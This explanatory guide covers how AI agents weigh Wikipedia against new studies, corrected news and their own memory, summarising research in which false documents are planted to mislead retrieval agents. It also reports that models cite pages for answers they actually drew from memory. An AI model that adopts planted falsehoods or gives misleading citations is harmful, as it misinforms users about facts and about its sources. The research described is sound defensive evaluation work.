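When a single new study contradicts a Wikipedia passage based on a good review, an AI system should usually keep the review's conclusion and mention the study if it matters to the user. Wiki Education similarly tells its student editors to avoid nearly all individual medical papers, even good ones by top researchers, and to use articles that review many studies. One reason is that a single trial can find a benefit by chance. If a treatment does nothing and each of 20 trials has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An agent that searches for evidence of a benefit may find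 that trial.

### Comparing times in the news

Early news reports are often wrong. Wikipedia's "Don't jump the gun" page warns editors that information changes rapidly in the first hours of a major event and advises them to wait for confirmation. An assistant that has to answer immediately can instead compare when the event happened, when each reporter gathered the facts, and when an editor last changed the relevant sentence.

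Take an invented case in which a factory explodes at 14:00:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:40 | A news agency reports 12 deaths, citing a witness |
| 15:05 | An editor adds the figure to Wikipedia and cites the agency |
| 18:00 | The fire service finishes searching the building and announces 7 deaths |
| 18:30 | The agency corrects its story to 7 |
| 20:00 | Another website publishes a summary with the figure of 12 |

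At 20:30, a user asks for the death toll. The newest page and Wikipedia both use a figure that came from the witness at 14:40, so they count as one source, and their information is older than the fire service's. The system should answer 7 and give the time of the fire service's announcement. If a hospital reports an eighth death at 21:00, the fire service's count can still be correct for the people who died in the building.

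A source whose facts predate a change doesn't contradict a later source. An article from May that names one chief executive and a filing from June that names another may both be right for their dates. If the user wants the current name, the system should look for the most recent source about the job itself, because a newer story about something else may repeat an old title.

A correction supersedes the original report, even where other pages have quoted the original. It is usually good evidence, since news organizations have little reason to admit a mistake they didn't make. The system should open the current version of any story that an article cites and look for a correction notice. In the factory case, the agency's corrected story no longer supports the Wikipedia sentence that cites it.

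Some counts remain disputed long after the event. The News Literacy Project's *Breaking news reports can be hit or miss, because accuracy takes time* contrasts early, unverified rumors about Hurricane Katrina in 2005 with the thorough reporting that followed. Yet estimates of the death toll still range from fewer than 1,000 to more than 1,800. In such cases, an assistant should give the range and, if it can, explain what each estimate includes.

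Dates also matter when a system assesses complaints about Wikipedia. Roth noted that editors had already changed the exact wording he objected to, and the Associated Press reported that they had added his comments by the afternoon his letter appeared. A system that compares the letter with today's article will find a different text from the one he criticized. It needs to check the revision history for the version from before the complaint.

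### One false summary against the records

Preferring the right source helps only if an agent keeps reading until it reaches that source. *DRNoise* (July 2026) tested whether AI research agents do this, using 100 questions of ten types, such as choosing a supplier, finding a date or adding up costs. For each question, the researchers wrote two chains of records that lead to the same right answer, though no single record contains it, and placed them in a large collection of other pages. Each agent answered every question twice, once with this collection and once after the researchers had added an ordinary-looking document with a wrong answer in plain words.

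In one question, an agent must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To find the answer, Brindle Components, the agent has to match supplier codes to names, check when certificates expire, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. The added document, a short review in an invented trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

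All five models in the main comparison used the same agent software. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and an agent could run for up to 100 rounds. The scores are averages of three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the false answer on questions it had got right without the false document.

| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Drop in points | Switched to the false answer |
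|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

The four strongest models lost 66 to 88 points. Qwen's small drop isn't evidence that it is more robust, because it had few right answers to lose. A similar drop occurred in different agent software, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

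#### Why the agents stopped checking

In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4's searches returned that document and at least one true record. But it made fewer searches, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16% of runs, down from 45%. In one run the researchers examined closely, it switched to the false answer on 68 questions and had retrieved a complete chain for only ten of them.

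A simple model from the paper shows how a small tendency to stop can do so much damage. Suppose an agent needs *m* further steps to disprove the false answer, and before each step it has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting that answer. It ends up with the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If an agent has a 20% chance (*s*) of stopping before each of five steps, it will stop early 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), even if it is always right when it finishes. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using the budget. This shows that an agent's overall accuracy can be far lower than its accuracy when it finishes, but nobody has measured *s* for real agents.

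Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In one run, GPT-5.4 made nine searches, compared with five on the same question without the false document. The results showed that Palisade Coatings met all the conditions. They also showed, twice, that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. GPT-5.4 answered Rook Machining anyway. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

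#### What helped

The researchers then changed the instructions or the documents, using one run of GPT-5.4 for each variation. Every row includes the false claim.

| Variation | Right answers out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
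| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| A true report with the answer replaces one chain | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was to make sure that the retrieved documents supported the agent's answer. It may have helped so little because the false document does support the false answer. The two more specific instructions worked much better, but they were warnings about the kind of document the researchers had planted. Someone defending against unknown kinds of false text wouldn't know what to warn about. But a builder using Wikipedia knows in advance that the article is a summary, so it's reasonable to include the warning about summaries.

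GPT-5.4 trusted a forum post less than a trade review, but it trusted an official audit report no more than the review. The bottom row suggests that the model could reason from the records well enough. When it had all the records at once, it answered every question correctly without the false document and 91 with it.

The false documents were all invented business texts, not encyclopedia pages, so the experiment can't show how far an agent would defer to Wikipedia. Newer models may check more carefully.

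The test also makes deference look worse than it would be with a reliable reference, because the added document was always wrong. Suppose an encyclopedia's statement is right 97% of the time and an agent working from records is right 82% of the time, which is about GPT-5.4's score without the false document. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the encyclopedia's chance of being right when they disagree is 0.97 × 0.18 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.82), or about 85%. If the agent has every relevant record and is right 99% of the time, that chance falls to 0.97 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.99), or about 24%. An agent should therefore work through all the relevant records before it overrules a good reference, because an incomplete set is often worse evidence than the reference's summary.

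### Checking an article against its own citation

For a Wikipedia article, the first records to check are usually in its footnotes. Suppose a user asks whether Roth had heard about Broyard's ancestry before writing *The Human Stain*. An article might answer that he had heard nothing before he began, and learned of it only months later, with a footnote to his open letter. An agent can check the sentence in four steps:

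1. *Split the sentence into claims.* The first is that Roth had heard nothing about Broyard's ancestry before he started the book. The second is that he learned of it months later.
2. *Read the whole document.* Partway through the letter, Roth wrote that he knew nothing of Broyard's family or parents. An agent that stopped there would think the footnote supported the first claim. Further on, however, Roth recalled someone telling him in 1958 that Broyard was rumored to have Black ancestry. He wrote that he didn't "lend much credence" to it, and that he didn't know the truth when he began the novel.
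3. *Look for an innocent explanation.* The letter doesn't contain the second claim, but the editor may have taken it from somewhere else. In a 2008 interview, Roth had described a magazine article about Broyard's life that came out months after he began the book. The second claim may simply need another footnote. The first is wrong, because the letter contradicts it.
4. *Decide what the document can prove.* The letter settles what Roth said about the rumor. It can't settle how much he really knew, since it is his own account. Bliss Broyard argued that he could have learned many details of her father's life from published sources.

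The assistant can then answer from the letter:

> Yes, but Roth said he had heard it only as a rumor. He wrote in 2012 that someone had mentioned it to him in 1958 and that he hadn't given it much credence. He said he didn't know the truth when he began the novel.

A contradiction like this is much stronger evidence against an article than a cited source that doesn't mention the claim, which is common in Wikipedia. It can also reverse the choice between two sources. In the earlier example of the bridge, the article's date of 1932 had a 79% chance of being right against the newspaper's 1934 because the two sources were independent. If the article cites that same newspaper for 1932, they aren't independent, and the article's date is probably a copying mistake. The system should then answer 1934 unless it finds another source for 1932.

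## When the reference disagrees with what the model remembers

Sometimes a system has only the model's own memory to compare with a Wikipedia article, with no ruling, filing or news report available. The formula for two conflicting sources still works, with memory as the second source. But memory has no publication date, it is weakest on obscure subjects, and some of it comes from older copies of the article it now contradicts.

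### Where a model's memory comes from

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' memory of Wikipedia is as recent as that date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the words of each version. The version a model predicts best is the closest match to its memory.

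The open model RedPajama trained on a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its memory best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data dated from before 2023. Most of that older text came from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose new releases include many old pages. The software that removes duplicates missed near-copies. The developers of another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the dataset still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied.

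All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have cleaned their data since. A mismatch can also be avoided, since models trained on a dataset that deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 did match that date. Unless a developer has checked for a mismatch, a builder should treat the published cutoff as the latest date the model's memory could reflect and assume that much of it is older.

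How well a model remembers a fact also depends on how often the fact appeared in training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Cited but Unused* that earlier work found memory good enough for popular subjects but poor for rare ones. Memory is therefore least useful for checking obscure articles, which most need a second source.

When the article and the model's memory agree, the memory may have come from the article, which would make them one source rather than two. Suppose a model recalls the true date of an event 60% of the time. If the article's date is false, a model that learned the date elsewhere might give the same false date 2% of the time, but a model that learned it from an older copy of the article might do so 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio of agreement, as evidence that the article's date is true, is 30 if the memory is independent of the article (0.60 / 0.02) and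 only 1.2 if it isn't (0.60 / 0.50). If the two cases are equally likely, the false-date rate averages 26% and the ratio is about 2.3 (0.60 / 0.26).

If the revision history shows that an editor added the sentence after the developers collected their training text, the model can't have learned the fact from that sentence, so agreement is worth more. It still isn't worth the full 30, because the editor and the model may have relied on the same older source, or the editor may have asked a chatbot.

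Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret, since an editor may have updated the page after the model was trained. The model can give an outdated name as confidently as a current one, so its confidence doesn't show whether the page has changed since training.

### When models follow the page

Early experiments gave very different results on how easily a page can override a model's memory. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in real passages, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), models that read one fluent false passage switched to its answer about 96% of the time. But when they read several conflicting passages, they favored the one that matched their memory.

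*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, each with a page whose answer the researchers had altered by varying amounts. When a model's memory was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o followed the page 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The models followed the page less often when the altered answer was far from the truth. For example, Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1976. GPT-4o accepted 1965 from the page but rejected 1899 and 2053.

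Models also kept their remembered answers more often when they were confident, as measured by the probability they gave to the words of those answers. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the two answers to each question. They compared the remembered answer's probability rank among all remembered answers with the page-based answer's rank among all page-based answers, and took the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it kept a wrong remembered answer despite a correct page in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. This trade-off is more attractive when most pages are wrong, as they were in this test, than with Wikipedia.

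Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the early results conflict because the experiments put models in different situations. If a model is given only a page and a question, the quality of the page's text matters most. If the model has already given its own answer, how well it learned the fact matters most. If the instructions name the source to use, they outweigh everything else.

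To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with one false sentence. The study measured how well known each subject was by its Wikipedia page views. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Saw the false sentence with the question | Had answered first, obscure subject | Had answered first, well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
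|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

DeepSeek's figures in the middle columns are low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time after answering first. The experiment supports the claims about instructions and well-known facts, but it didn't vary the quality of the text, so the part of the framework about text quality depends on comparing older studies. One of those comparisons looks mistaken, because it contrasts *Adaptive Chameleon* with a paper that has the same identifier in the reference list, so the two may be the same study.

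A model told to ignore the page would lose everything the page gets right. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested milder instructions on 15 systems. The strict version told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft version told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The researchers changed one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer, then counted how often each system gave that answer to questions it had answered correctly without documents.

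The strict instruction raised this rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. On one set of trivia questions, seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, adopted the false answer 22% of the time under the strict instruction and 10% under the soft one. Four agents trained to search the web adopted it 48% of the time under the strict instruction and 38% under the soft one. Average rates were highest when the false statement came near the end of the passage.

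A separate check with 500 questions and two small models was used to test whether the strict instruction had a benefit. The strict instruction raised the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points. When the models had answered incorrectly from memory, correct documents fixed about as many answers under the strict instruction as under the soft one (70.4% and 72.4% for one model, 73.0% and 72.9% for the other).

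This doesn't settle which instruction is better for Wikipedia, because its pages are rarely wrong. Suppose 3% of relevant statements are false, the model can answer half of the questions correctly without the page, and the strict instruction adds 12 points of harm when a statement is false. A gain of only 0.4 points from correct pages on the other half of the questions would cancel that harm. The check was too small to rule out such a gain. The questions also came from 2017 and 2018 datasets, so we can learn little from them about facts that changed after training. A model whose training data predates a new prime minister can treat the predecessor's name as a "well-known fact."

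### Choosing an answer without more training

An instruction applies the same preference to every question. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model answer twice, once from memory and once after reading 20 Wikipedia passages, and then uses the model's own probabilities to choose between the two answers. This requires no extra training.

The method adds two scores. The prior margin measures how plausible the page's answer seems from memory alone:

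*M*(prior) = log-probability of the page's answer − log-probability of the remembered answer,

where the model sees only the question. The logs are averages per token (a word or part of a word), so that long answers aren't penalized. The binding margin measures how much the question and passages together support each answer. For each one, the software takes its log-probability given the question and the passages, then subtracts its log-probability given the passages alone. This removes the advantage of a name that merely appears often in the text. The margin is the result for the page's answer minus the result for the remembered one. The system follows the page if

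*M*(prior) + 0.5 × *M*(binding) > −1.5.

Suppose that, from memory, the model assigns a log-probability of −3 to the page's answer and −1 to its remembered answer. The prior margin is then −2. If the binding margin is 1.5, the total is −1.25 and the system follows the page. If the binding margin is 0.5, the total is −1.75 and the system keeps its remembered answer.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 42.6 across two sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the right answer. Always answering from memory scored 37.3, and always using the passages scored 36.3. The method closed about 41% of the gap between the better of those two scores and the score from a perfect choice every time. It chose memory in 60% of the cases where memory was better and the passages in 76% of the cases where they were better.

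The method doesn't account for time. A newly appointed official's name is implausible given what the model remembers because it is new, and the prior margin counts that against the page. The threshold of −1.5 also stays the same however reliable the pages are. The researchers tested the method only on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

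Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked inside the model for something that controls whether it answers from memory or from the text it is given. Each layer of a model represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for questions alone and for the same questions after a false passage, at the layer where the two differed most. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model reads a new question pushes the answer toward memory, and subtracting it pushes the answer toward the given text.

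This worked in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a question came with a false passage, pushing toward memory raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Google's Gemma. The same direction worked on other datasets. Pushing toward the text raised Llama's score on the RGB benchmark from 62% to 82%, but RGB uses deliberately false documents and rewards a model for repeating them. On CRAG, which uses real retrieved pages, the four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

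Steering a model toward its memory lowered accuracy even when there was no conflict. On questions the model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The method controls how much a model relies on the page, but a builder still has to decide how much it should. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

### Citations on answers that came from memory

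A model can answer from memory and still attach a link to a page. Abbas and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked again. A model that gave the false number was using the passages, while one that repeated the original number was using memory, since the passages no longer contained it.

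In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested this way came from memory. Larger models in the same family generally had higher rates. The rate also depended on how far off the false year was. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it was 8.5% when the year was off by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 to 200. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

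Such a citation misleads even a careful user. Suppose a model remembers that a museum opened in 1976, and the assistant links to a Wikipedia article that gives the same year. A user who opens the link finds the date and assumes the assistant got it there. But the assistant might have answered 1976 whatever the retrieved pages contained, even if a more recent one gave a different date. It may keep answering 1976 even after editors correct the article. And if the model learned the date from an older copy of the article, the matching dates aren't independent evidence that the museum opened that year.

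Abbas and colleagues tried to detect remembered claims with software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with its remembered answer. That makes sense in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 remembered claims had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the text. Searching each cited passage for the claim's number would therefore have caught all 35. In ordinary use, the search wouldn't help when the cited page contains the remembered number, which it often does.

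The best detection method compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The method mostly detected what the model had memorized, whether or not the model used it. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the number without the passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them.

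About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were more useful. They gave both the altered number and the one the model remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. An assistant that did this reliably would give the user both the page's answer and its own reason for doubting it. Current detectors can't reliably tell afterward which answer came from the page and which from memory, so a builder should keep the two apart from the start.

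### How to compare the two

1. *Ask for the remembered answer before showing the page.* Even irrelevant text can suppress memory. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which six models dropped their trained answer in over 60% of cases after reading any added text. The system should ask in a separate session, because a model that has already answered in the same conversation is more likely to stick to its answer. Ordinary software can then make the comparison.
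2. *Ask several times.* Ten samples with varied wording show how stable the answer is, and this works even if the model doesn't provide token probabilities. Stability isn't accuracy, so a builder should check how often answers given nine or ten times out of ten are right on similar questions, and use that figure as the probability for memory.
3. *Check whether the fact could have changed since training.* A birthplace can't change, but an officeholder, a sports record or a population can. The system should decide this by the type of question, because the model may not know that anything has happened. For facts that can change, it should lower the probability for memory, assuming that memory is older than the published cutoff.
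4. *Compare the answers.* The system first checks the age of the disputed sentence, as it would for vandalism. If the page and memory agree, they count as one source unless the sentence is newer than the training text. If they disagree, the two probabilities go into the formula for conflicting sources. If neither answer clears the confidence threshold, the system needs a third source.

These extra samples take time and money, so they make sense mainly when the page is the only source or an error would be serious. Most of the steps can run in parallel with the search.

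### Two worked cases

Suppose a new account changes Albert Einstein's birthplace on Wikipedia from Ulm, Germany, to Toledo, Ohio, without citing a source. Ten minutes later, a user asks where Einstein was born. The model answers "Ulm" in all ten samples, and a birthplace can't have changed since training.

Suppose a user asks who a country's finance minister is. The Wikipedia article names Ana Ruiz, in an edit made five months ago that cites the government's announcement. The model answers "Paul Weber" from memory in all ten samples. Its memory of Wikipedia best matches text from two years ago, and this country replaces its finance minister in 30% of years. The chance that Weber has kept the job for two years is 0.7², or 49%, so the remembered answer is at most 49% likely to be right today.

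The first two rows of the table are assumptions about each case, and the rest follow from the formula for two independent sources.

| | Einstein's birthplace | The finance minister |
|---|---|---|
| Page's chance of being right before the comparison | 5% | 97% |
| Memory's chance of being right before the comparison | 99% | 49% |
| Page right, once they disagree | 0.05% | 94% |
| Memory right, once they disagree | 98.9% | 3% |
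| Both wrong | 1% | 3% |

In the Einstein example, the assistant should answer "Ulm" and needn't mention the edit. It shouldn't cite the current article, which gives a different answer, but it can open the last stable version and cite that. That version probably won't add much evidence, because the model may have learned the birthplace from an earlier copy of the article, but it gives the user a source that contains the answer.

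The assistant should name Ruiz as the minister and cite the announcement after opening it. Ten identical answers of "Weber" show that the model learned the name well, but not that Weber still has the job. The article may also explain the conflict by listing Weber as Ruiz's predecessor, which would fit what the model remembers.

The answer would be different if the edit naming Ruiz were an hour old and had no source. Memory couldn't settle the question, because the model would answer "Weber" whether the appointment was real or a hoax. The assistant would need confirmation from outside Wikipedia.

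## Testing whether a model defers to the right degree

An ordinary accuracy test can't show a builder whether these checks work. If 97 of 100 test pages are right, a model that copies every page scores 97%, even though it would repeat any falsehood it read. A test in which the added page is always false, as in DRNoise, has the opposite flaw, because an agent can do well by ignoring that page.

The goal is calibrated deference, which means following a source as often as it is right in cases of the same kind. Matching the source's overall accuracy isn't enough. If 97 of 100 pages are right, a model could follow 97 pages but reject three true ones and repeat all three false ones.

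### Measures

Suppose a builder writes 100 questions and pairs each with two versions of a page, one that gives the right answer and one altered to give a wrong answer. Three hypothetical systems answer every question twice, once with each version. The score is again right answers minus wrong ones.

| System | Right pages: right / wrong / abstained | Score | Wrong pages: right / wrong / abstained | Score |
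|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the page | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | −100 |
| Always answers from memory | 60 / 40 / 0 | 20 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 20 |
| Checks the page | 92 / 2 / 6 | 90 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 40 |

The system that checks scores best on this test because the test has far more wrong pages than Wikipedia does. If 97% of pages are right, the system that always follows the page averages 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 100 = 94, and the one that checks averages 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 40 = 88.5. Checking scores higher only if fewer than about 93% of pages are right, or if a wrong answer loses more than about ten points. For hour-old edits that are right half the time, checking averages 65 and always following averages 0. A builder should report the scores for right and wrong pages separately, then combine them using the actual product's error rates and penalties for wrong answers.

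Tests can also measure how often a model adopts a planted falsehood. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) count only the questions that the model first answered correctly without the misleading claim. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then sees a page with a planted wrong answer for each question and gives that answer on 40 of them. If 15 of those 40 are questions it first answered correctly, its adoption rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 25 are excluded because the model had already missed those questions, so the page may not have caused the error. This restriction made a large difference for GPT-5.4, which chose the false option in 21.4% of all trials but in only 10.1% of those where it had first answered correctly.

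Models also change some answers by chance, so the test needs a control in which the added text is irrelevant. It should also measure how often a correct page fixes an answer the model got wrong from memory. Without this measure, a model that ignores every page would get a perfect score.

Calibration error measures the gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to another 50, of which 30 are right. It is ten points too confident on the first group and has no calibration error on the second, so its average error is five points.

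A system can have no calibration error and still be useless. If half the pages in a test are right, a system that gives every page a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good page from a bad one. The Brier score catches this. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability that the page is right and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Another system might sort the pages into two equal groups, giving 90% to pages that are right 90% of the time and 10% to pages that are right 10% of the time. It is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.09.

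Both measures depend on the mix of pages. A system that correctly gives ordinary Wikipedia statements a 97% chance of being true will look badly overconfident if the test's builder has altered half of them. Measuring calibration requires a natural sample of pages, or results weighted by how often users encounter each kind of page.

### Preferences among named sources

Models favor some sources over others even when the content is the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another.

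The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked. The models picked right-leaning stories much more often when those stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for certain sources.

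Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. For some models and sets of sources, the stated rankings differed widely from those Khan and colleagues inferred from the models' choices. The form of a source's name also affected those choices. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its X handle.

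Some preferences for sources are sensible. For example, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A test for Wikipedia should therefore look for preferences that don't match accuracy. A builder can show a model the same paragraph with the label "Wikipedia", with Wikipedia's web address, with the name of a site that mirrors Wikipedia, and with no label, then compare how often the model follows the paragraph in each case.

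Most of those models were small, and all are now old. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 agents, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others.

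Agents' preference for certain sites could outweigh quality. The researchers also paired results where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at the comparisons in which the agent chose only one of the two. At the median, agents chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site they avoided, but 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. The site's name itself had an effect, since hiding names weakened the preference and putting a preferred site's name on the same content made agents choose it more often. Supplying details missing from a listing also weakened the preference, which suggests that agents had been using the site's reputation in place of that information.

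Neither study tested conflicts of fact. They do show why a builder should vary the source's name while holding the text constant.

### Sources with a stated reliability

Ravikiran and Vohra also told models how reliable a source was. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning off, and added a sentence attributing a wrong option to a source that is "correct N% of the time". The table shows how often each model switched to that option after first answering correctly.

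| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 may have deferred too little when the source's stated accuracy was 90%, though it looks the most robust in that condition. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself. When a model with that accuracy disagrees with a source that is right 90% of the time, the formula for two independent sources gives an 83% chance that the source is right and an 8% chance that the model is. If the source is right 20% of the time, the chances are 12% for the source and 41% for the model. A model that weighed the stated accuracy properly would therefore switch to the source's answer often at 90% and rarely at 20%. Gemma and Claude changed in that direction, while GPT-5.4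 and Qwen barely responded to the number.

This calculation uses GPT-5.4's average accuracy, but the table includes only questions it first got right, and it may have been more confident on those. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence, and they caution that their results don't establish that any model deferred too much. Because the claim was always wrong, a low rate of accepting it looks good whatever the reason. Adding correct claims from the same source, so that the source is right as often as the prompt states, would fix this.

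Models also switched more often when the prompt attributed the wrong option to a subject expert (41.1% of the time) than when it attributed the same option to most people who had seen the question (12.5%).

### Sources compared with users

Developers already test models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts. A model can pass such a test and still accept a wrong answer attributed to a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, attributing it to the source changed 45% to 88% of answers that had been correct. Most models gave in to the source more often than to the user. The exceptions were OLMo 2, which responded to both about equally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not make more errors in either case.

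The researchers also looked for the two tendencies inside open models. For each tendency, they found a direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguished prompts with the endorsement from prompts without it, then removed that direction. In three models, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11 points. The two directions' effects were less distinct when the user was wrong. In OLMo 3.1, removing either direction cut agreement with a wrong user by about the same amount (37 and 34 points).

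Deference to sources therefore needs a separate test. The 45% to 88% range doesn't measure how much of the deference was excessive, because "verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer, which gives a model some reason to believe it. Kumar and Chopra also didn't test whether models could still learn from correct sources after losing the source direction. Developers who make a similar change should test this before using the modified model.

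### Tool results compared with plain text

When an assistant looks something up, the software returns the page in a message called a tool result. A model might trust a tool result more than ordinary text with the same content. Bronder (2026) tested this in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* by asking Claude Opus 5 to give the color code assigned to an item or abstain.

In the first study, the model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came from an earlier statement by the assistant. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 for the tool result and 0 of 24 for the earlier statement. These results seemed to show a special trust in tools, but a third study did not show this pattern. In that study, the model was told in advance to expect two records, and both appeared in the same message, one as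 a tool result and one as plain text. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did.

So the tool format wasn't necessary for the model to accept a false record, and the third study found no sign that the format gave records more authority, though the rates in that study were too close to 100% for a small effect to show. The model also had no evidence that any record was false, so following one was a reasonable way to do the task. These results all come from one model on one artificial task.

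The rate for tool results fell by half in four days under the same settings, so builders should test all the conditions they compare on the same day, and repeat the tests. Marking a record "unchecked" didn't reduce the use of false codes (15 of 24). In a separate run, the model had a reliable checking tool, used it in all 144 trials, and never gave a false code. A test that offers no way to check a claim may therefore overstate how readily a system accepts false claims in actual use.

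### Misjudging a source and failing to use the judgment

A model may follow the wrong source because it misjudged the source's reliability, or because it judged the reliability correctly but didn't apply that judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues separate the two problems in Learn2Discern, their test with news outlets.

The researchers asked models to rate each outlet before reconsidering an answer. The models were moderately good at judging which outlets were reliable, but they only partly used that knowledge when revising their answers. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with outside reliability scores, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. How far they moved toward an outlet's figure had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.089 with the outside scores.

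The paper treats 1 as the ideal for that last measure, which is too strict. How far a model shifts its answer should depend on its confidence in that answer and the plausibility of the new figure, as well as on the outlet. The comparison that matches claims by question and size of error is fairer, and the models did barely better than chance on it.

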